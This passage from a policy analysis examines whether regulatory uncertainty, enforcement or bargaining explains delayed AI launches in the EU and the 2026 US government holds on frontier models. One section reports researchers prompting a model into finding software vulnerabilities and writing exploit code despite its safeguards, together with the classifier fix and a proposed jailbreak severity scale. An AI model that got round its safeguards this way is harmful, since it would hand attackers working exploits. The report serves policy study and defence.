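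GovAI attributes the higher EU rate to slower clarification and more aggressive enforcement. Slow clarification prolongs uncertainty, while aggressive enforcement is closer to stringency because it makes a breach more expensive. The two also reinforce each other, since Calfee and Craswell's model implies that a firm facing a vague standard becomes more cautious as its chance of being caught rises.

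Meta's record fits both explanations. According to Arnal, the Irish authority, which supervises Meta in the EU, reported that it accounted for 87% of the bloc's GDPR fines, most of them against Meta. That history gives Meta reason to fear enforcement. But Meta also has an unusually large stock of personal posts to train on, so an unanswered question about training data would hurt it more than it would hurt a company without a social network.

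Meta may also account for much of the overall gap. Its EU rate was 11 percentage points higher than its UK rate, compared with 4 points for all four companies together. If Meta made a fifth of the releases, it would account for a little more than half of the gap. Four points is only about 15 releases in eight years, and a few decisions by one company could have affected several of them.

Missing language support, one of the non-regulatory causes GovAI identified, would also produce a gap between UK and EU launches. A company can launch an English-language model in the UK without translating anything, while the EU has 24 official languages. Ireland offers a way to check this explanation because it is English-speaking and in the EU. A company held back only by translation could launch there on the same day as in Britain, while one worried about GDPR would leave Ireland out too.

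Market size alone should have led companies to launch sooner in the EU, which has more than six times as many people as the UK, because they give up far more sales by staying out of it. They were slower to launch there, which strengthens the case that something about the EU's rules or regulators was holding them back. Politics could also play a part, since withholding a model from a large market puts pressure on legislators, and the EU has been debating changes to its data rules. Some cases that look like doubt about the law could then be explained by dislike of it.

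Arnal's subtitle is *It's Not Regulation, It's Implementation*, and GovAI's figures support only part of that claim. The UK has one regulator and gives quicker answers, yet companies withheld about two thirds as many releases there as in the EU. If the EU would have the UK's rate under British-style enforcement, implementation explains roughly a third of the EU cases, and the rest come from the law that both places share or from the companies' own reasons. Implementation's share could be larger, because a company that plans one launch for all of Europe may delay the UK release over a problem that exists only in the EU.

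### The period since August 2026

GovAI's records end two months before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models before release, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers therefore have more to lose if a launch goes badly, so the earlier absence of delays caused by the Act is weak evidence about whether it delays launches now.

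Early signs of compliance suggest that some developers may be releasing models without meeting all of the act's requirements. The act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used for training. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had assessed 39 of these summaries and listed another 20 as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Most developers that published summaries named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version they had used, so outsiders could not work out which pages were in the training data. Unless the missing summaries belong to older models, which have until August 2027, some developers were selling models without a required document. That is closer to the "calculated non-compliance" that Hacker and colleagues heard about than to withholding.

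The count also covers only four American companies, so it excludes Apple, Microsoft and every Chinese or European developer. It covers models but not the features built on them, so it leaves out a voice assistant that a company keeps off European phones but whose model is available to European developers. Features may well be delayed more often than models, since the DMA affects how a gatekeeper connects AI to its own services.

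### Products that were never built

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked for the abandoned projects that release records leave out. They studied decisions not to build an AI system ("non-development") and decisions to stop building or using one ("abandonment").

They began by reviewing research papers, journalism and reports from industry and civil society, and sorted the reasons they found into six categories: ethical concerns, feedback from people with a stake in the system, technical difficulties during development, the organisation's priorities, lack of resources, and legal or regulatory concerns. The legal category includes the cost of complying with AI or data protection law, fear of liability, disputes over intellectual property and "lack of regulatory guidance", which is the only one of the four that is plainly about uncertainty.

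Chappidi and Singh then applied the categories to two sets of real cases. The first came from AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies that held 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the recorded responses for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal", then removed cases in which the organisation had only modified the system or had later brought it back. That left 91 cases, about 4% of the database. For the second set, they surveyed people who work on AI systems and received 28 usable responses, which described 12 abandoned projects. A case could have several reasons.

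| Reason for abandonment | 91 incident cases | 12 abandoned projects in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance | 45–48 | 5 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37–38 | 2 |
| Technical difficulties | 23–26 | 12 |
| Organisational priorities | 3–10 | 7 |
| Shortage of resources | 4 | 6 |

A range means the paper gives two figures for the same count. The survey column uses the project-by-project list, which shows two projects with legal concerns, although a summary table in the paper shows only one.

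Legal concerns contributed to about four in ten of the public cases and one in six of the private ones. The difference comes largely from how the researchers found the cases. Systems enter an incident database because they caused controversy, often over privacy or discrimination, and 85% of the 91 systems were already in use when their owners abandoned them. In those cases, the law usually mattered because someone complained that a working system had broken it. These cases are evidence of enforcement and public pressure, but they provide little evidence on whether unclear rules stop companies from starting.

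The survey is better suited to that question, and in it legal doubt was rare and never the only problem. One team abandoned a tool for finding business contacts in sustainability while collecting data, because the data was hard to get and the team worried about complying with laws such as GDPR. The other abandoned project was an AI assistant to help software engineers with infrastructure. Its team was the only one to cite a lack of regulatory guidance, but this was one of fifteen reasons, including changing priorities, weak support from leadership and a schedule that was too long, so clear guidance would probably not have saved the project.

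Twelve projects are too few for a reliable percentage. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of abandoned projects with legal concerns could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. Chappidi and Singh recruited respondents through professional networks. Fourteen were in the United States and only seven in EU countries, so most were not working under the rules that GovAI studied. Some of the abandoned systems may also be revived. Several respondents expected their organisations to revisit the idea if they had more time or staff. The researchers also excluded some public cases, including Uber's suspension of its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, after which the company carried on in Pittsburgh.

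Stated reasons can also be incomplete, which affects GovAI's attributions as much as these. Critics had raised concerns about misinformation before Stanford took down its language model Alpaca in 2023, but according to Chappidi and Singh, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it.

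## Case histories: Google, Meta and Apple in the European Union

GovAI's regulatory cases group together delays caused by uncertainty about a rule and delays caused by unwillingness to comply with it. Some companies may also keep products out of a market to get the rule changed. The delays of Google's chatbot Bard, Meta's AI models and assistant, and Apple's AI features are among the best documented in Europe. Each company's actions after regulators answered its questions give some evidence of its motive.

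### How to tell doubt from bargaining

Bargaining can keep a company out of a market even when it understands the rule and could afford to comply. Suppose staying out of the EU for a year costs a company €30 million in profit, and the company sees a one-in-four chance that its absence will persuade legislators to soften the rule. Holding out pays if the softer rule would be worth more than €120 million (30 ÷ 0.25). The softer rule's value includes savings on the company's other products, so a company with dozens of affected products has more reason to bargain than a company with one. It also includes savings in other countries that might copy the law. The European Commission says many jurisdictions have copied GDPR and many are adopting or considering rules like the Digital Markets Act.

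The table sets out what an outsider would expect to see under each explanation.

| What to check | Doubt about the rule | Unwillingness to meet a known rule | Bargaining pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company asks for | An answer | A cheaper duty | An exemption or a new law |
| What follows a clear answer | A launch or a final "no" within months | Continued absence, or a launch once the engineering is done | Continued absence until officials concede or the company gives up |
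| Which products it withholds | Those under the unclear rule | Those that are expensive to adapt | Sometimes products that the rule barely affects |
| What rivals under the same rule do | Many also wait | Those with lower costs launch | Most launch |
| What the company says in public | Little | Little | It blames the rule and appeals to users or legislators |

A company's behaviour after regulators give a clear answer is the best evidence of why it withheld a product, because staying out of a market loses money. Publicly blaming regulation is easy, so it is weaker evidence. Apple, for example, has to tell European customers why their phones lack an advertised feature, whatever its motive. Motives can also be mixed, since a company in real doubt may lobby for clarity while hoping for a softer rule.

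### Google's Bard, 2023

Google opened Bard to users in the United States and the United Kingdom on 21 March 2023. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, which showed other developers that a European regulator would act against a chatbot already on the market. On 10 May Google extended Bard to 180 countries and territories but left out the EU.

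In June Google told its main EU privacy regulator, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, that it planned to launch in the EU within days. Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner, told Politico that his office had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment. GDPR requires a company to write this assessment, setting out the risks to people and the steps taken to reduce them, before it uses personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights. The commission asked for the assessment and sent further questions. Google said publicly that it had been talking to privacy regulators and wanted to address their concerns.

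Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, about four weeks later than planned and 114 days after the British launch. Google had added a page explaining how Bard used personal data. Users could choose how long Google kept their conversations, turn off storage of their activity, and object to some uses of their data. The Irish commission credited Google with more transparency and better user controls but did not approve the product. Google agreed to review Bard and report back after three months.

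Regulatory uncertainty explains part of the delay. Google could not know whether the regulator would accept its reasoning, and it launched soon after they talked. But the duty to write an impact assessment was established and well known, so some of the delay came from Google's failure to submit its paperwork on time. There is little sign that Google used the delay to bargain, since it did not ask for an exemption or campaign against the law. Missing language support may have contributed to the delay in Germany or Spain, since Google added support for more than 40 languages on the day of the European launch, but it cannot explain the delay in English-speaking Ireland.

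In September 2024, after Bard's EU launch, the Irish commission began a formal inquiry into whether Google had properly assessed the privacy risks before it trained PaLM 2, the model Bard used at that launch. Google had therefore accepted some remaining legal risk when it launched, as the theory predicts for a hosted service that a company can switch off.

### Meta's training data and models, 2024 to 2026

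Meta planned to train its models on adult Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, starting on 26 June 2024. It relied on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent, and offered users a form to object. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. On 14 June, Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission.

The commission welcomed the decision, which it said followed "intensive engagement" with the company. Meta called the request "a step backwards for European innovation" and pointed out that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. It said that without local information it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", so it would not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in the EU for now.

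A month later, Meta told the news site Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, but not in the EU, because of the "unpredictable nature" of the regulatory environment. Meta said the problem was GDPR rather than the AI Act. It said it had briefed regulators months before announcing its training plan and received little feedback, then dozens of questions after the pause. If this account is accurate, Meta had good reason to find the regulators hard to predict.

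On 25 September 2024 Meta published Llama 3.2. Its licence terms withheld the multimodal models from individuals living in the EU and companies based there, while the smaller text-only models remained available. The restriction did not apply to people using products that others had built on the models. An American company could therefore build a photo assistant on Llama 3.2 and sell it to Germans, while a German company could not lawfully build the same assistant. The exclusion mainly limited Meta's own legal exposure and did little to protect Europeans from the model. It also burdened European developers, who are well placed to complain to their governments.

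Six days earlier Meta had joined Ericsson, Spotify and other companies in an open letter asking for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" on the use of European data to train AI. The letter is consistent with both uncertainty about the rules and bargaining, since the companies asked for clear decisions and also argued for the ones they wanted.

### What regulators clarified, and how Meta responded

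The European Data Protection Board's opinion of December 2024 confirmed that legitimate interest could be a legal basis for training AI models. It also described measures that would help a company's case, such as giving people time to object before training starts and letting them object without stating a reason. But under the opinion, an authority could in some circumstances order a company to delete a model it had trained unlawfully.

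Meta launched Meta AI in the EU on 20 March 2025, three months after the opinion. The first version handled only text, and Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data. In June 2024, however, Meta had said that an assistant without such data would not be good enough to launch. The missing data therefore cannot have been an absolute obstacle. Either Meta had feared other legal problems with the assistant, or it had tied the launch to the training dispute to put pressure on regulators.

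In April 2025 Meta announced that it would restart training and said the board's opinion had confirmed that its original approach was lawful. The Irish commission listed the changes Meta had made since the pause, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form, a longer notice period, removal of identifying details from the training data, and filters on the model's output. The commission also required Meta to report on how well the measures worked. On 23 May a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the plan. Training began on 27 May, eleven months later than Meta had first intended.

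The training pause therefore fits the pattern expected from regulatory uncertainty fairly well. Meta asked for an answer, received a mostly favourable one, and went ahead within about five months. In the UK, where the regulator moved faster, Meta also went ahead sooner.

Meta's exclusion of Europeans from its multimodal Llama models passes the test less well. Meta released Llama 4, whose models all handle images, in April 2025, almost four months after the opinion, yet its licence still excluded individuals and companies in the EU. Doubt about the AI Act does not convincingly explain the exclusion either. The act gave models already on the market by August 2025 a two-year grace period, so Meta had a reason to release Llama 4 in Europe before then. Other developers released comparable models there. The French company Mistral, for example, published the weights of Pixtral, an image-reading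 model, two weeks before Llama 3.2 came out.

Meta had more to fear than Mistral because it holds billions of users' photographs, many of them showing faces, and the Irish commission had already imposed large GDPR fines on it. The December opinion did not settle how the law treats image models built on such material, so some doubt may have remained. The evidence does not rule out any of the three explanations. Meta's later conduct shows at least a strong dislike of the rules. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The withholding does not seem to have lasted, since GovAI found no publicly released model that any of the four companies it studied had kept from Europeans in the first five months of 2026.

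### Apple Intelligence, 2024 and 2025

On 21 June 2024 Apple said that it would not bring three features to the EU that year because of "regulatory uncertainties" created by the Digital Markets Act. They were Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools for writing, summarising and making images, and two features that let people control an iPhone from a Mac and share their screens. Apple feared that the Act's requirement to give rivals equal access would force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called the announcement a "stunning, open declaration" that Apple was using AI to shut out competitors.

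Apple released its Apple Intelligence tools in the United States on 28 October 2024 and said that day that iPhone owners in the EU would get them in April. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) dates the European release to spring 2025. It came on 31 March, about five months after the American one. British iPhone owners had been able to use the tools since December, so Irish owners waited more than three months longer, even though the tools already worked in British English.

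No public ruling explains the change of plan. The Commission opened proceedings in September 2024 to specify Apple's duties, but did not issue its decisions until March 2025, months after Apple announced its European launch date. The decisions concerned headphones, watches and televisions rather than AI tools. Apple may have received private reassurance or decided that the legal risk was smaller than it had said.

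Apple Intelligence had also become easier to launch in Europe. Apple had promised a more capable Siri that could use a person's data and act inside other apps, but in March 2025 it postponed that part everywhere. The European release therefore lacked the feature most likely to cause a dispute, because an assistant that reads messages and controls apps raises far more questions about what rivals may do on an iPhone than a tool that rewrites an email.

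In September 2025, Apple listed features it was still withholding from the EU, including control of an iPhone from a Mac, and complained that the Commission had rejected its proposals (Apple, 2025). One of them, live translation through AirPods headphones, arrived in the EU that December, three months after its release elsewhere. Apple attributed that delay to the extra engineering the act required. The delay looks like the result of a known rule rather than of uncertainty, since Apple knew what it had to build and launched the feature once it had built it.

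### Siri AI, 2026

Siri AI has the deep access to a phone that Apple Intelligence lacked in 2025. In its June 2026 notice, Apple said that the EU's reading of the law would force it to let any virtual assistant read and send messages, make purchases and control other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. It warned that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photographs. Apple proposed the Trusted System Agent, a software intermediary through which other companies' assistants would use the same capabilities as Siri AI. It offered to launch Siri AI in the EU at once and introduce the intermediary over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this plan and all of the company's other proposals.

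Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, gave a different account the next day. He said that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a compliant solution, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said the exemption would have denied Siri AI's rivals an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users, and compared the Commission to a police officer who cannot excuse a driver from the speed limit. Markeviciute also quotes him as saying that Apple had failed to develop interoperability solutions that met EU standards for privacy and security, the same concerns Apple had raised.

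The two accounts may describe the same proposal. If Apple launched Siri AI immediately and opened access to rivals over the following 18 months, it would be "gradually rolling out" a solution while exempt from its full duty. Apple and the European Commission mainly disagree about whether Apple may have a head start. They also disagree about how complete the plan was, since Apple says it had designed a solution and the Commission says Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply.

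Article 6(7) of the act requires gatekeepers to give rivals equal access. Gatekeepers may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of the system if they can justify them. The act also lets the Commission suspend or waive duties in a few cases, such as a threat to public security or to the economic viability of a gatekeeper's EU business, but not to accommodate a new feature's launch schedule.

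Apple did not withhold Siri AI from Macs or the Vision Pro headset, which the gatekeeper rules do not cover (Lefebvre 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*). The commentary *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* argues that the Mac launch counts against a pure security explanation because Macs are more open than iPhones. The argument has some force, since Mac owners already install software with wide access to their files. But Apple has no duty to open Siri's privileges to rivals on a Mac, so the launch is also consistent with its stated fear of what other assistants might do. The launch does show that Apple considers Siri AI itself safe enough for Europeans, and its objection is to giving rival assistants the same access.

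### How much doubt was left

Apple had some reason to be unsure about the security exception, which the Commission had read narrowly in its 2025 decision on the company. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission refused to let Apple choose which companies could benefit from access, and said that legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications and rejected them. The Commission also considered trust too subjective a test.

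On 16 July 2026, five weeks after Apple's announcement, the Commission decided how Google must apply the same article to AI assistants on Android phones. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes 11 features that Google must open, including voice activation, access to data stored by apps and the ability to carry out tasks inside them. For five of the most sensitive features, Google may admit only assistants that meet objective privacy, security and integrity conditions. A Wolters Kluwer article points out that the April draft had no such certification scheme, and that the final decision contradicts the Commission's earlier reasoning on Apple. The article suggests that the Commission may regard AI agents as riskier than headphones.

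In June, therefore, Apple could not have known that the Commission would accept vetting for AI assistants. The most recent reading available to Apple was the strict one. The July decision improved the worst case, which under the bad news principle should have made a launch more attractive. The decision binds only Google, but Apple could have proposed a similar scheme for the iPhone.

The decision also gave Google a long time to comply. Most of the measures are due by August 2027, more than twelve months after the decision, and Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. Gemini, Google's assistant, can keep its privileged access in the meantime. The Commission refused Apple's request for 18 months. The difference is that Google's assistant was already on European phones when the Commission began the proceedings. Apple could fairly complain that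 a gatekeeper did better by launching first and settling the terms later. But a company that did so would still risk an investigation and a fine, because a decision specifying its duties does not establish that it complied before.

Apple has not taken that risk. On 30 June its chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke by video with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital policy commissioner. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that neither side said what, if anything, they had agreed. The dispute was still open in mid-August. Apple released Siri AI in English on 14 September, and Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported that it planned to add these languages in October. Apple announced the additional languages on 26 October, but none of its headlines up to 13 November is about a launch on European iPhones.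 Neither side has announced a settlement, so Siri AI was probably still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU at the start of December 2026.

Translation cannot be the obstacle, since three of the new languages are official EU languages and English is spoken in Ireland. Doubt about the rule also explains little, since Apple asked for time rather than clarification. The act lets a gatekeeper ask the Commission whether its planned measures would comply, but neither side's account mentions such a request. Four months after the Google decision, Apple had still not announced a European date.

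This leaves unwillingness and bargaining, which are harder to separate. Apple's earlier request to repeal the act and its naming of the law in the headline of its notice support the bargaining explanation. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, calls the notice unusually sharp and reports that critics see a deliberate attempt to put pressure on the EU. The timing is weak evidence for bargaining. The announcement came five weeks after the 3 May 2026 deadline for the Commission's first review of the act, but Apple presents its new software every June.

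It is just as plausible that Apple is unwilling to give rivals equal access. Apple earns much of its profit by making its own products work together better than anyone else's, and equal access would reduce that advantage for as long as the rule lasted. It may prefer to sell iPhones without Siri AI. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, expects Apple to start selling phones with Siri AI to about 500 million Europeans soon. Whether it does depends on how many customers it loses in the meantime. People seldom change phones over one feature, and iPhone owners can still install other companies' chatbot apps, though without the same access to the system.

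Apple's next steps should help show which explanation is right. If it adopts something like Google's certification scheme and launches once the software is ready, the main obstacles were probably engineering and the cost of compliance. A launch soon after the Commission grants a longer transition would suggest that Apple was bargaining. If Apple goes to court and launches only after a judgment, there was probably a real legal dispute, although companies can also use litigation to delay. If it never launches, even under terms that Google has accepted, it probably values exclusive access to the iPhone more than European demand for Siri AI.

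### The safeguards that came out of the delays

The changes that companies made before releasing their products mostly concerned personal data or competition.

| Product | Wait in the EU | Changes before release | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 114 days after the UK launch | Privacy information, control over stored conversations, ways to object, a later report to the regulator | Privacy notice and objection rights |
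| Meta's training on Europeans' posts | 11 months after the planned start | Clearer notices, simpler objection form, longer notice, removal of identifying details, output filters | Objection rights and data protection |
| Multimodal Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | Excluded by licence at release | None for Europeans | None |
| Apple Intelligence | 5 months after the US launch | None announced | None |
| AirPods live translation | 3 months | Engineering to meet the access rules | Interoperability |
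| Siri AI on iPhone and iPad | No date announced | Apple proposed an intermediary for other assistants | Interoperability with security controls |

The privacy changes benefited people. An Instagram user who did not want a model trained on their old posts had a better chance of hearing about it and objecting in 2025 than in 2024. But most of these safeguards would not make a chatbot less likely to give dangerous medical advice or help someone write malicious software. Meta's output filters come closest to a safety measure for the model itself, but they were part of a plan to protect personal information.

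Interoperability can even add to the danger if it gives poorly secured assistants control of people's phones, so the conditions in the Google decision matter more for AI safety than anything the companies changed during their delays. According to a Wolters Kluwer article, Google can require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the risks of software acting on a user's behalf, and can suspend an assistant if there is consistent evidence of serious harm to users. The article warns that the conditions are abstract and that Google, which competes with the assistants it will judge, has to define them. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, after which each applicant should receive a decision within four weeks.

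## US government holds on frontier models in 2026

Google, Meta and Apple each decided when to enter the European market, but in the summer of 2026 the US government forced one developer to withdraw two models and asked another to limit a launch. It did so although no statute required developers to seek approval for AI models. Developers preparing releases that summer had good reason to doubt what the government would allow, so the period is a useful test of whether doubt alone leads companies to withhold products.

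### The June order on early access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses those measurements to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. A further clause provides that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models.

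In May, Trump had cancelled a signing event for an earlier version. PBS quoted him as saying he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. That version allowed 90 days for review, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

The shorter period still left developers unsure when they could sell a covered model to the public. The 30 days come before release to other trusted partners, not the public. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long such partners may have exclusive access to a model.

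### The forced withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June, a week after the order and before the framework existed. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter imposing the ban gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched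 both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including its own Haiku 4.5, produced the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the rival models, which makes the claim easier to check.

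An official gave Axios another reason for the hold, which Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeated. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could fix a faulty safeguard, but it could only wait for the government to improve its defences.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote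 of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. A few days before the controls ended, Fortune (2026) had found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government, so other developers could not learn from the episode how to avoid the same treatment.

The withdrawal is poor evidence that uncertainty leads companies to withhold products. Anthropic launched Fable when the rules were very unclear, and withdrew it after a directive that left little doubt about what it had to do. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily. Launching under unclear rules fits the option theory for a hosted product, which a company can launch early and switch off if the news is bad. Anthropic also cut off Americans, which the ban did not require, but only because it had no practical way to cut off foreigners alone.

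The episode gave other developers more to fear. Before June, an American company releasing a model that the government disliked might have expected a difficult conversation. Afterwards, it had to consider losing the whole product in one evening. Under the bad news principle, a worse possible outcome gives a company more reason to wait. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

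The legal basis was also doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export-control law was a strained fit for the directive. A Biden-era rule would have created the category covering a model's trained parameters, but the Trump administration had rescinded that rule in May 2025. A developer might therefore win in court, but a lawsuit would probably last much longer than 19 days.

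### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the directive, the government asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. But the official who spoke about Anthropic had described an earlier, failed attempt to get that company to pause, so OpenAI may have been the first to agree rather than the first to be asked.

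OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had shown the government its plans and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners. It said it had told the government about the partners' participation. That makes the government's role sound modest, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a larger one to staff. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI described a process in which it sent names and the government gave feedback. About 20 companies had access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

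On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The wait may have delayed OpenAI by less than 12 days, since it had planned two more weeks of testing by people trying to break the safeguards. The preview was also a regulatory pilot, because the government responded to it.

The request clearly narrowed the launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. It is less clear whether OpenAI agreed because of uncertainty. The company knew what the government wanted but not what would happen if it refused, and Anthropic had just lost two models. OpenAI wrote that it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability", which makes most sense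 if it expected a refusal to bring a longer delay. The left-leaning Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had noticed Anthropic's treatment. This is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI has not said so.

OpenAI was also unsure about the model itself. It wrote that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. Clearer regulation would not remove this uncertainty.

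### The unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House briefed leading AI companies on the finished testing framework, then declined to publish it. Only participating companies are allowed to see the details, and the AI Now Institute, a research group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them.

Public knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If that is right, even the companies at the briefing had some doubt about which of their models were covered.

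Developers should reportedly submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. This adds to the delay, because the review cannot run alongside the early stages of a company's own testing. A month is also a long time when frontier developers are competing so closely. The company's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review. This could reduce the risks of internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of its model, which most rules for released products do not cover.

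The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most. This could help their makers by sparing them a review. But some open-weight developers told Nolan that customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, and others did not know whether they could submit a model. The harm they described was lost business rather than postponed releases.

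On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the AI testing framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

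Anthropic has been more open about its dealings with the government. In the post announcing the end of the export controls, it made four commitments. Before releasing models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated officials access to the models and their safeguards. It will also quickly report serious ways around those safeguards, dedicate staff and computing power to joint research, and work toward a voluntary security standard for the industry. The post lists no government commitments in return, so another developer could make the same commitments and still be unable to predict whether officials would ask it to hold back a model. Anthropic also called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

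### Whether any developer held back because of unclear rules

Anthropic withdrew its models under orders, and OpenAI limited its launch on request. It would be much better evidence of the effect of uncertainty if a developer had chosen to postpone a model because it could not tell whether the model was covered or what officials would do. Company statements and press reports about the events of 2026 do not describe such a case.

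The closest example of a developer withholding a model because of regulatory uncertainty is Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April, which The Information compared with the GPT-5.6 preview. But Anthropic was worried about the model's hacking abilities, and it acted about two months before the executive order. Developers also kept releasing models after the framework was in place. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September.

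Some delays may have stayed hidden, because outsiders see a normal launch if a company submits a model to officials for 30 days and announces it afterwards. Anthropic's promise of early access for officials makes hidden delays more likely. Companies also have reasons to keep delays quiet. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not welcome news that it was afraid to release a product. GovAI's launch records end in May 2026, so they cannot help identify these cases.

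However, option theory suggests that such cases should be rare, because waiting is worthwhile only if the company expects to learn something soon. The order lets the largest developers ask officials whether a model is covered, and smaller developers had no publication date to wait for. Neither group had much to gain by postponing a launch in the hope of clearer rules, and both could lose customers to a faster competitor.

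Some companies tried to reduce the uncertainty instead. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. A shared scale could have given both sides a basis for discussing Fable before the government acted. However, the government has no duty to follow the companies' proposal.

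### Licensing or voluntary review

Adam Conner argues that the administration has created a licensing system without publishing its criteria. In a piece for the Center for American Progress, a think tank, he concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the steps do so together. The government sets the standards, decides who gets early access and approves the public launch, as it did for GPT-5.6. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) also questions which models the framework covers and who can see it.

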